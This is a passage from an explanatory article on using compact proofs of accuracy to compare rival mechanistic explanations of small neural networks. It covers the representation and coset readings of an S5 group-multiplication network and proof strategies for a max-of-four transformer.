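# Using compact proofs of accuracy to choose between rival explanations of a small neural network

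## What does it mean to prove something about a trained network, and what are groups and cosets?

A compact proof of accuracy is a calculation that guarantees a neural network answers at least a stated share of its inputs correctly, and that takes less work than trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using explanations of how a network works to shorten the calculation. If a good explanation shortens the proof, the proof can also be used to test the explanation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the podcaster Filan that the project began with wanting proofs and turned into a way of grading explanations, largely because proofs about networks are so hard to get.

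A neural network is a big arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the formula gives the right output on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished formula follows, and nobody needs to know it for training to succeed. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that procedure afterwards by analyzing the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with only observing a network's outputs. A *reading* of a network is an account of the algorithm that its weights carry out.

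Two teams have published incompatible explanations of the same small network, which was trained on a mathematical task. Such networks should be relatively easy to explain, because researchers can list every input, know every right answer and can draw on a developed theory of the task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to multiply the elements of a group (a mathematical object, explained below) and concluded that the networks do it by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt that setup and reached "completely different conclusions". They argue that neurons detect whether a group element belongs to certain subsets, called cosets.

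Both teams worked carefully, inspecting weights and removing parts of the network to see whether accuracy fell. But a theory about tens of thousands of numbers can fit every measurement made and still get the mechanism wrong. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier team's evidence fits their own reading equally well. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, distinguishes the theorem that a given algorithm multiplies group elements correctly from the empirical finding that a trained network uses it. It makes this distinction for the matrix algorithm, but the same distinction applies to any other.

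There is also more direct evidence that such ties are common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search through small networks trained on XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The search found many sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent ways to match the neurons in a single sub-network with logic gates. These explanations contradict one another, but all pass the field's strict causal tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the usual tests can leave a dispute open, it makes sense to look for a stricter one.

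### Verifiers and proofs

Call the share of all possible inputs on which a network is right its accuracy, and write it α(θ), where θ stands for the weights. A *verifier* is a program that takes the weights θ and a reading π, encoded as a string of symbols, and returns a number V(θ, π). It has to satisfy one condition:

V(θ, π) ≤ α(θ) for every θ and every π.

This is *soundness*. The number is a lower bound on accuracy whatever reading the program receives, including a false one.

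Two sound verifiers need no explanation of how the network works. The first ignores the weights and always returns 0. This bound is valid because accuracy can't be below 0%, and it takes almost no computation, but it is *vacuous*, meaning that it carries no information about the network. The second, the *brute-force proof*, runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. It returns the exact accuracy but takes more computation than any other option worth considering. An intermediate verifier, which also needs no explanation, runs the network on half the inputs and counts the other half as wrong. For a perfect network, this gives a bound of 50% with half the computation. Gross, in conversation with Filan, treats the line of such compromises as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. An explanation that captures something real should give a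 better bound than this baseline for the same amount of computation.

A reading can contain the sentence "this network is 100% accurate", but a sound verifier may not rely on it. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to the group networks, explains in a footnote that a verifier that accepted such claims without checking them would sometimes return a number above the true accuracy, and so would no longer be a verifier.

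A reading therefore works like a hint in arithmetic. To show that 8,051 is not prime, someone given the hint "try 83 × 97" only has to do one multiplication. A wrong hint would give a different product and prove nothing, but it couldn't make a prime number pass as composite. Similarly, the verifier has the network's weights and must check against them whatever it uses from the reading. Where the reading leaves part of the network unexplained, the verifier must assume that part behaves as badly as it could, which is called *pessimizing*. This keeps the bound valid, but can make it very low even when the unexplained part does no harm in practice.

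It may seem odd to call the output of a program a proof. The proof consists of a general argument and a record. The argument, which people have so far written with pen and paper, establishes that for any weights at all the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy. The record, or *trace*, lists every arithmetic step of one run on one particular network. If the trace ends in 0.95, then the argument turns that into a theorem: this network is right on at least 95% of its inputs. Anyone who doubts it can go through the trace line by line. (Wu and colleagues set aside the small rounding errors of computer arithmetic, so strictly speaking their theorems concern the network as it would behave with exact numbers.)

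The general argument is short compared with the list of weights, and even shorter compared with the trace, so Gross and colleagues take the length of the trace as the *length* of the proof. Since the trace grows in proportion to the program's running time, a faster verifier means a shorter proof, and a proof is *compact* if it needs less computation than brute force. Researchers measure the computation by how it grows as the network and its inputs get larger, by counting arithmetic operations, or by timing the program. They don't count the months somebody spent finding the reading, just as the search for 83 and 97 didn't count.

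*Tightness* is how close the bound comes to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the two, so a bound of 60% on a network with 100% accuracy scores 0.6. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) matches tightness with an explanation's accuracy and compactness with its simplicity, and notes that the two trade off. A verifier can always save time by checking less and assuming the worst about whatever it leaves unchecked. Neither measure is therefore enough on its own to judge an explanation, and a proof counts in an explanation's favor when it is both compact and tight.

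Brute force is practical for some toy networks. According to Gross, it takes about a minute for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, but for twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Brute force is quick on the group networks, and the researchers already know that these networks are accurate. They use a compact proof to test an explanation of the network. The explanation describes regularities in the weights, which let a verifier treat many inputs as one case, and the work saved shows how much of the network the explanation covers.

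### Groups, subgroups and cosets

The task on which the two teams disagree is multiplication in a group. The smallest example that shows everything needed is the group of permutations of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A *permutation* is a rule that sends each of these numbers to one of the three, with no two going to the same one. The notation 231 means the rule that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The six permutations are 123 (which changes nothing), 213, 132, 321, 231 and 312.

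To multiply two permutations, x ⋆ y, apply y first and then x. Take 213 ⋆ 132. The rule 132 sends 1 to 1, and 213 sends that 1 on to 2. It sends 2 to 3, which 213 leaves alone, and 3 to 2, which 213 sends to 1. So 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the product is 231. In the opposite order, 132 ⋆ 213 comes out as 312, so the order of the factors matters. The full table, with x down the side and y along the top, is this:

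| x ⋆ y | 123 | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **123** | 123 | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 312 |
| **213** | 213 | 123 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 321 |
| **132** | 132 | 312 | 123 | 231 | 321 | 213 |
| **321** | 321 | 231 | 312 | 123 | 213 | 132 |
| **231** | 231 | 321 | 213 | 132 | 312 | 123 |
| **312** | 312 | 132 | 321 | 213 | 123 | 231 |

A *group* is a set with a multiplication that, like the one in the table, follows four rules. The product of two elements is always in the set. Moving the brackets in a product of three elements doesn't change the result. Multiplying by one of the elements (here 123) changes nothing. Every element has an inverse that undoes it, as 312 undoes 231. Mathematicians call the group in the table S3.

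A *subgroup* is a smaller set inside the group that is itself a group. The two permutations that leave 3 where it is, 123 and 213, form a subgroup H, because multiplying them in any combination gives one of the two. The set {123, 231, 312} is another subgroup.

A *coset* is the set you get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. If the fixed element is on the left, the result is a left coset. Multiplying H on the left by 132 gives {132, 312}, and multiplying it on the left by 321 gives {321, 231}. Together with H itself, these left cosets divide the six permutations into three pairs. Two permutations are in the same pair exactly when they send 3 to the same number. Both members of H send 3 to 3, both members of {132, 312} send it to 2, and both members of {321, 231} send it to 1.

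Multiplying on the right instead gives the right cosets H, {132, 231} and {321, 312}. These group the permutations by which number they send to 3, which is 3 for H, 2 for {132, 231} and 1 for {321, 312}. Knowing which coset a permutation belongs to therefore gives partial information about it, and several such pieces of information can together identify the permutation.

### Representations

Matrices, square tables of numbers, can also be multiplied, and the order matters. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x ⋆ y). You can then multiply group elements by multiplying their matrices, without looking at the group's multiplication table.

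Each permutation in S3 corresponds to a movement of an equilateral triangle onto itself. The triangle here is centered at the origin of the plane, with its corners numbered 1, 2 and 3 counterclockwise and corner 1 at (1, 0). The permutation 231 is a rotation by 120 degrees, whose matrix has the rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). The permutation 132 swaps corners 2 and 3, which is a reflection in the horizontal axis, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying the reflection's matrix by the rotation's gives the rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (−√3/2, 1/2). That matrix sends corner 1 to (−1/2, −√3/2), which is corner 3. It sends corner 3 to corner 1 and leaves corner 2 in place. So it is the matrix of 321, and 132 ⋆ 231 = 321, as in the table.

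Some representations split into smaller ones. For example, we can also write the permutations of three objects as 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the three coordinates of a point in space. These matrices all leave the direction (1, 1, 1) fixed, because shuffling three equal numbers changes nothing. In the plane perpendicular to that direction, they rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, as above. The 3 × 3 representation therefore splits into a trivial part, along (1, 1, 1), and the triangle representation.

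A representation that cannot be split any further is called an *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*. S3 has three irreps. The first assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The second, called the sign, assigns 1 to the permutations 123, 231 and 312, and −1 to the other three, which each swap two numbers. The third represents the permutations as rotations and reflections of the triangle. Every other representation of S3 is a combination of these three, roughly as whole numbers are products of primes.

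### The task and the network

With five objects instead of three, the same definitions give the group *S5*, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. The permutations that leave one chosen object in place form a subgroup of 24 elements, with five left cosets and five right cosets. *S5* has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, which use matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the irreps of size 1 is the sign, which is 1 for the 60 *even* permutations, which take an even number of swaps to build, and −1 for the 60 *odd* ones.

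The network has to fill in the multiplication table of S5. It receives an ordered pair (x, y) and should return x ⋆ y. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs. Wu and colleagues trained the network on a random sample 40% as large as the full table. Its accuracy is the share of all 14,400 pairs that it gets right, which would be less than 1% if it guessed.

The network has a single hidden layer, here with 128 neurons. For every possible answer z it computes a score, the *logit*:

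f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[ lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ], with i running from 1 to 128.

Each neuron i has a left weight lᵢ(x) for each of the 120 possible left inputs and a right weight rᵢ(y) for each right input. It adds the two weights for the given inputs. ReLU then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. For each of the 120 possible answers z, the neuron multiplies the result by an output weight uᵢ(z), which can raise or lower the logit of z. The bias term b(z) also raises or lowers each answer's logit, by a fixed amount. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. In this form, 46,200 numbers describe the whole network, and a reading has to explain them.

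One easily understood kind of neuron has a left weight of 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the opposite right weights. If x is even and y is odd, the weights sum to 2. If x is odd and y is even, they sum to −2, which ReLU turns into zero. In the remaining cases they cancel. An output of 2 therefore means the product is odd, so the neuron can raise the scores of the 60 odd answers and lower those of the 60 even ones. An output of zero is ambiguous, because it occurs for every even product and for one of the two cases with an odd product. A second neuron with the signs of these weights flipped outputs 2 in that case. Stander and colleagues found at least two neurons devoted to the sign in every network they trained. The disagreement is about the other neurons, which have to single out one answer among the remaining 60.

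The *margin* on a pair (x, y) is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The network is right exactly when the margin is positive, so a verifier has to show that the margin is positive on as many pairs as it can. The brute-force method computes 120 logits from 128 neurons for each of 14,400 pairs, which takes about 221 million multiplications. The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the size of the group.

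An explanation of the network can reduce this work. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a neuron's left weights are the same throughout each coset of a 24-element subgroup. Then five numbers describe all 120 weights, and the verifier can check this in one pass over them. In a trained network, the weights within a coset will be only approximately equal, so the verifier can build an *idealized model*, a copy of the network with the weights the explanation predicts. The verifier shows that the copy has a positive margin, then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the copy's. If the gap is smaller than the margin, the real network is right too. The gap is large if the explanation is wrong about the weights, and an explanation that leaves much unspecified saves the verifier little time.

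The matrix reading and the coset reading are both statements about the same formula, and the definition of a verifier doesn't favour either one. This leaves open whether a reading that leads to a shorter proof and a tighter bound than its rival is therefore the better account of what the network does.

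## What do the representation and coset readings each claim?

### Multiplying matrices

A network that could store and multiply irrep matrices would be able to fill in the group's multiplication table. Chughtai and colleagues argue that trained networks do this, in three steps. The left and right weights turn the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some irrep ρ. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x ⋆ y). The output weights then give each candidate answer z the score

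tr[ρ(x ⋆ y) ρ(z⁻¹)] = tr ρ(x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹).

Here z⁻¹ is the inverse of z, and tr stands for the *trace*, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

This score is highest for the right answer. If z = x ⋆ y, then x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹ is the identity, the element that changes nothing. Its d × d matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is d. No element has a larger trace. Repeating any element of a finite group enough times gives the identity, so the d eigenvalues of its matrix (the factors by which the matrix multiplies certain special directions) are complex numbers of size 1. The trace is their sum, so it is at most d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1.

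The triangle matrices of S3 are a small example. For x = 132 and y = 231, the right answer is 321, which scores 2. The answers 123, 231 and 312 score 0 because x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹ is a reflection for them, and 213 and 132 score −1. Only the right answer gets the top score because the triangle irrep is *faithful*, meaning that every element has its own matrix. The sign irrep of S5 isn't faithful, and it gives the same top score to all 60 answers of the right sign. It can still help, since the right answer gets the top score from every irrep and a network can add the scores from several irreps.

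Chughtai and colleagues took one S5 network apart in detail. If they are right, its logits should be sums of traces, which anyone can check without looking inside. The traces of two irreps accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One was the sign. The other was the four-dimensional *standard* irrep, the S5 counterpart of the triangle: shuffle five coordinates, and leave out the direction in which all five are equal. When the researchers replaced the real logits with this two-trace approximation, the network's loss fell by 70%. (Loss is the measure of error that training pushes down. A network that scored all 120 answers equally would have a loss of about 4.8, and this one had 0.0000024.)

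The weights looked right too. The left weights contained 17 independent patterns out of a possible 120, matching the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the single entry of the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 dealt with the standard irrep and seven with the sign, and two were never active. Removing the part of the hidden layer's output that varies with the standard matrix of x ⋆ y raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that vary with x alone or with y alone made no difference. The researchers could also recover the matrices ρ(x ⋆ y) almost exactly from the hidden layer by changing coordinates.

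Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, but the choice of irreps varied. Across 50 S5 networks that differed only in their random starting point, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep appeared most often. The two five-dimensional irreps and the other four-dimensional one, whose matrices are the standard matrices multiplied by the sign, appeared less often. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, though some used more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected an irrep's dimension to predict how often it appeared. They couldn't explain why the standard irrep was more common than the other four-dimensional one, which performs better for the same total size of weights. Wu and colleagues later explained why some irreps appear more often than others with their own reading, which uses finite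 sets of vectors called ρ-sets. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers still learn which irreps a particular network will use only after training it.

Nearly all this evidence concerns what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out of it. The multiplication itself has to happen in the neurons, and a neuron can only add two numbers and cut off negative sums. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues show how four neurons manage it. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then

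ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

For the larger irreps they conjecture that something similar happens. They give a formula for multiplying entries that are 0, 1 or −1, but it subtracts a constant inside each ReLU, and their network's hidden layer has no such constant. The network also has only 128 neurons, and multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 products, or 256 neurons at four per product. They suggest that the network uses an efficient method such as Strassen's algorithm, but that needs 49 products for matrices of this size, which would still take 196 neurons.

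### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and another 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that one neuron's weights took only a few distinct values and were nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 elements. For every neuron and every subgroup, they then compared how much the neuron's weights varied within cosets with how much they varied overall. For more than 99% of neurons, some subgroup's cosets accounted for at least half of the variation, and for the vast majority less than a millionth of it remained within cosets. Deleting the few neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

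The sign neuron is the simplest coset neuron. Its subgroup is the set of even permutations, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. The cosets of x and y determine the coset of their product. Apart from the trivial cases, no other subgroup of S5 has this property, so the other neurons need a different method. According to Stander and colleagues, they use a pair of *conjugate* subgroups, one for each input. Conjugating a subgroup H by an element g means replacing each h in H with g ⋆ h ⋆ g⁻¹, which for permutations is the same as relabeling the objects. For example, the subgroup H₁, which leaves 1 in place, is conjugate to H₅, which leaves 5 in place.

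Suppose a neuron is to detect whether x ⋆ y sends 5 to 1. Since y acts first, this depends on two numbers: the one that y sends 5 to, and the one that x sends to 1. The product sends 5 to 1 exactly when they are the same. The number that y sends 5 to depends only on which left coset of H₅ contains y, and the number that x sends to 1 depends only on which right coset of H₁ contains x. The neuron therefore needs just five different left weights and five different right weights. Stander and colleagues give an example with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on one side and their negatives on the other. (They compose permutations in the opposite order, so they describe the set as the permutations that send 1 to 5.) The table shows the sum of the two weights before the ReLU:

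| | y sends 5 to 1 (weight −4) | y sends 5 to 2 (−2) | y sends 5 to 3 (0) | y sends 5 to 4 (2) | y sends 5 to 5 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x sends 1 to 1 (weight 4)** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **x sends 2 to 1 (2)** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **x sends 3 to 1 (0)** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **x sends 4 to 1 (−2)** | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **x sends 5 to 1 (−4)** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The weights cancel only on the diagonal, where the product sends 5 to 1. As with the sign neuron, a positive output shows that the product is outside the set, but an output of zero doesn't show whether it is inside or outside. A second neuron with all the signs flipped is active in the ten cases below the diagonal, so both neurons are off only when the product is in the set. The output weights are lower for the 24 answers in the set than for the other 96, so those 24 score lower than the rest whenever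 either neuron is active.

There are 25 such sets, one for each way of sending a number a to a number b. Together their detectors single out one answer by elimination. If the product is 21345, the detectors for "1 to 2", "2 to 1", "3 to 3", "4 to 4" and "5 to 5" are off, and the other twenty are on. The wrong answer 12345 belongs to the sets "1 to 1" and "2 to 2", whose detectors are both on, so it loses points twice. Two different permutations always disagree about at least two numbers, so every wrong answer loses points at least twice, and the right answer loses none. With two neurons each, the 25 detectors need only 50 of the 128 neurons. Trained networks are less tidy. Many use a mixture of subgroups, although all of them have at least a few neurons for the subgroups that leave one number in place.

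### What the second team could not reproduce

Stander and colleagues confirmed the earlier team's observations that the weights concentrate on a few irreps and that the logits correlate with traces. Except for the sign irrep, they found no evidence for two others, that the weights work as a lookup table of irrep matrices and that the hidden layer multiplies such matrices.

They explain the observations they did confirm with a *Fourier transform*, which splits a function into simple components, such as the pure tones in a sound. A function on a group has one component per irrep, built from the entries of that irrep's matrices. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can contain only certain components. If the subgroup is one that leaves one number in place, the function can contain only a constant and the standard irrep's component. Any neuron with weights like those in the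 table will therefore seem to use the standard irrep, even if the network never forms its matrices.

The two readings predict similar logits. Stander and colleagues suggest that the network in effect counts the cosets that a candidate z shares with the product x ⋆ y. For the 25 sets above, z and x ⋆ y share one coset for each of the five numbers that they send to the same place. The trace of the standard irrep at x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹ is always one less than this count, so a correlation between logits and traces doesn't distinguish the two readings.

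The evidence from inside the hidden layer has the same weakness. Chughtai and colleagues report that 39.6% of the variation in their standard neurons' outputs comes from x alone, 37.1% from y alone and 11.3% from the product, with 12.1% left over. The neuron in the table multiplies no matrices, yet its shares are similar, at 38.8%, 38.8%, 11.8% and 10.6%. Recovering ρ(x ⋆ y) from the hidden layer is not decisive either. A detector's average output over all input pairs with the same product depends only on whether that product is in the detector's set. Arranging these averages for the 25 detectors in a square gives, apart from scale and a constant, the 5 × 5 matrix that permutes coordinates as x ⋆ y does. That matrix contains the standard irrep, which a suitable change of coordinates will isolate.

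Some evidence favors the coset reading. The three-step algorithm doesn't require weights to be constant on cosets, yet almost all of them are. Chughtai and colleagues had seen a sign of this in a two-dimensional plot of their network's embeddings (the weights that encode its inputs), where the points clustered by cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They weren't sure that this meant anything. Stander and colleagues also found that neurons detecting the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, whereas neurons for different but conjugate subgroups had a correlation of about zero. They take both figures as evidence against the representation reading, which doesn't predict the first. The second is weaker evidence, because different entries of an irrep's matrices are uncorrelated, so neurons that handled different entries could also have unrelated output weights.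 Stander and colleagues tested the coset reading further by altering the networks, but Wu and colleagues dispute how much those tests show.

### Where the readings agree, and what they leave open

Both teams are right about single neurons. Wu and colleagues found that, in every S5 network they examined, each neuron's weights come from one irrep and are constant on cosets. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some theoretical support for the single-irrep property in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied networks that square the sum of the two weights instead of applying ReLU, and that train on the whole multiplication table. They proved that, in an idealized version of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep (in some groups, together with its complex conjugate). They fully describe how the neurons then combine only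 for commutative groups, which exclude S5.

A function built from a single irrep need not be constant on cosets, and a function that is constant on cosets need not come from a single irrep. The trace of the standard irrep comes from a single irrep, but only one element reaches its highest value, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several irreps. One would expect neurons that detect the cosets of a certain ten-element subgroup of S5 to use the two five-dimensional irreps about equally, but they use only one, and which one varies from network to network. Stander and colleagues write that they can't explain this. Their account of the Fourier evidence is therefore complete for subgroups that leave one number in place, but not for many others.

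The two accounts disagree about what the hidden layer computes. In the representation account, the layer holds the matrix of the product, and the output weights take its trace. In the coset account, it holds a collection of partial facts about where the product isn't, without any matrix multiplication. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) shows how much less information this requires. A full representation matrix distinguishes any two elements that have different matrices, while a single vector moved by those matrices distinguishes only the cosets of the subgroup that leaves the vector unchanged.

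Wu and colleagues, who defend a rival reading, point out gaps in both accounts. The representation reading leaves the ReLU step unexplained for every irrep except the sign. Knowing that a neuron's weights are some combination of the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) doesn't settle which combination, or how 119 neurons together compute a product.

The coset reading explains more about the ReLU, but it constrains the weights too little. Many choices of left and right weights cancel in the right places, and some of them would work badly. If the 2 in the table's left weights is changed to 3.99, and the corresponding right weight to −3.99, the sums are still zero only on the diagonal. But for some products outside the set the sum is just 0.01, so the neuron barely lowers the logits of the wrong answers. The reading also requires only that the output weights be lower inside the set than outside it. A neuron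 could meet that condition and still raise the logit of one wrong answer outside the set far above that of the right one. Finally, the reading leaves out the bias b(z), the fixed amount that the network adds to each answer's logit, which Wu and colleagues found to be large in practice.

They also worked out that the coset reading would guarantee perfect accuracy if the bias were zero, each neuron gave the same output weight to every answer outside its set, and enough detectors responded reliably to separate each answer from all the others. Stander and colleagues hadn't tested for these conditions, and the networks that Wu and colleagues trained don't come close to meeting them.

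## Do shorter proofs and tighter bounds track understanding?

Proofs can help to choose between readings only if a better reading leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues tested this on a simpler network, using a reading they had worked out themselves. The network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and four was the greatest length for which brute force was still practical. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total. The networks' average accuracy over all lists was 99.92%. They then wrote 102 verifiers, which they call proof strategies, and ran every verifier on every network.

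### A network that finds the largest number

The networks are *transformers*, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single attention head. An attention head gives each number in the list a weight and then takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute. If the list is t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the logit of a possible answer z is

f(z) = a₁C(t₁, z) + a₂C(t₂, z) + a₃C(t₃, z) + a₄C(t₄, z) + D(t₄, z).

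C(t, z) is what an attended number t adds to the logit of z. D(t₄, z) is the *direct path*, through which the last number affects the logits without passing through the attention head. The weights a₁ to a₄ are positive and add up to 1. They come from a table of attention scores S(t₄, t), which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. The weight of tᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power S(t₄, tᵢ). (The full formula also has small terms for a number's position in the list.)

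According to the reading, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The score S rises steadily with t and hardly depends on the last number. Each step up in t adds about 1.24 to the score on average, which multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The copying comes from C. C(t, z) is highest when z = t, where it is about 22 above its average for the other answers. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger. The direct path and the position terms are too small to matter much. When the researchers removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

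For the list 31, 50, 12, 20, the 50 gets almost all the weight, and the network copies it. The list 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder because the three 49s together get about 47% of the weight.

### How the reading removes cases

Gross told Filan that he started by choosing the proof length he wanted. He would decide, for example, that the computation could grow with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64), or only with its square. He then worked out which cases he could treat separately within that limit.

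The *cubic* proof uses little of the reading. It relies only on the division of the network into attention scores, copying and direct path, and on the observation that position hardly matters. For example, suppose the largest number in a list is 50, the last is 20, and the two remaining numbers are below 50. Gross and colleagues prove that if the remaining numbers differ, the network does at least as well as on the worse of the two lists in which they are equal. If the network is right with two 12s and with two 31s, it is also right with one of each. The verifier therefore checks one case for each number from 0 to 49, assuming the worst order of the list. If only the case with two 49s fails, these 50 checks prove that the network is right on 3 × 49² = 7,203 lists, where the 3 counts the possible places of the 50. Across all choices of largest and last number, the verifier checks about 179,000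 cases instead of 16.8 million lists.

A *sub-cubic* proof is too short to check every combination of largest number, last number and remaining number separately. The verifier instead relies on the claim that attention gives almost no weight to numbers well below the largest, so it makes little difference which numbers they are. With a largest number of 50 and a gap of 3, the verifier treats everything up to 47 as a single case and assumes that these numbers make the most harmful contribution possible. It counts every list that contains a 48 or a 49 as wrong. About 6,300 cases are left. The gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and because of them the verifier counts about 7% of all lists as wrong. The search for a suitable gap is long, but it doesn't count toward the proof's length.

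Some sub-cubic verifiers save further work on the table of attention scores. If the score depended only on the attended number, all 64 rows would be the same, so one row would describe the whole table. A table whose rows are all multiples of a single row has *rank one*. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, and its *singular values* measure how large each of them is. For the attention scores, the first singular value is on average about 620 times the second, so the table is very close to rank one. The verifier can calculate with the rank-one part and bound the remainder without computing the full table.

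### What the proofs cost and what they established

The table gives the average bound over the 151 networks for the main types of proof. Counts of operations and unexplained dimensions (defined below) are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
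| Same, without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Cheapest treatment of attention scores and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

(The first version of the paper, from June 2024, gave different figures: 2⁴⁰ operations for brute force, and bounds of 98.5% for the cubic proof and 83.2% for the best sub-cubic one.)

The shorter proofs beat the baseline of running the network on only some of the lists. With 2²⁵ operations, the baseline would give a bound below 0.01%, whereas the cubic proof gives 95.3%. The proof strategies also work for longer lists. For lists of five, ten and twenty numbers, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which by the paper's estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Gross's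 comparison in the interview with the training of GPT-4 was therefore much too low.

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if everything the proof takes from the reading were true. Brute force treats the network as a black box that produces 64 logits for each of 2²⁴ lists, which gives 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof treats the tables S, C and D as black boxes with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries each. Another 512 values for the position terms bring its total to 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

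Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, and Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities are nearly the same thing. A verifier has to go through whatever it treats as a black box entry by entry, so a proof with more unexplained dimensions will almost inevitably be longer. The trend also comes mainly from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs as a group. Within the sub-cubic group, proof length and unexplained dimensions each vary by only about a factor of two, with no clear relationship between them. The count of unexplained dimensions also depends on assuming that the reading's claims are true, so a false reading could score as well as a true one, and only the bound would show that it was false.

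The researchers' experience of writing the proofs is more persuasive. They couldn't shorten the part that deals with the copying table C. They knew that it copies, but they didn't understand how the network's smaller internal matrices produce the copying, so their verifiers had to multiply those matrices out in full. As a result, the last few proofs in the table need about as much computation as the best sub-cubic proof, even though they take shortcuts elsewhere. The researchers also learned from the proofs that the direct path depends little on what the last number is, since replacing every row of that path's table with the average row barely changed the bound.

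Gross went further in the interview, saying that a proof of reasonable size requires understanding. In the abstract, Gross and colleagues write only that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". The experiment supports only the weaker claim. The researchers found no short proof of the copying without understanding it, but they didn't prove that none exists.

### The test at fixed length

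From the top of the table to the bottom, the proofs generally use more of the reading and the bounds get worse. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues ask why more structure doesn't always give a better bound. They answer that a reading is a lossy summary of the weights, so a verifier that relies on it more heavily has to assume the worst about more of what the summary leaves out. Worst-case errors also build up when a verifier approximates several matrices that the network multiplies together. A loose bound from a very short proof therefore needn't mean that the reading is poor. To see whether the quality of a reading matters, one has to compare proofs of the same length.

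Gross and colleagues did this by keeping the verifier fixed and comparing networks. The claim that attention depends only on the attended number is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. To measure this, they divided the first singular value of each network's attention table by the second. A higher ratio means the table is closer to rank one, so the claim is more faithful to the network. If more faithful claims lead to tighter bounds, the same verifier should give tighter bounds for networks with higher ratios.

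They did, though the effect was modest. The clearest trend was in a class of proofs that limit the remainder of the attention table by means of its largest singular value. There the best-fitting line was

bound ÷ true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio,

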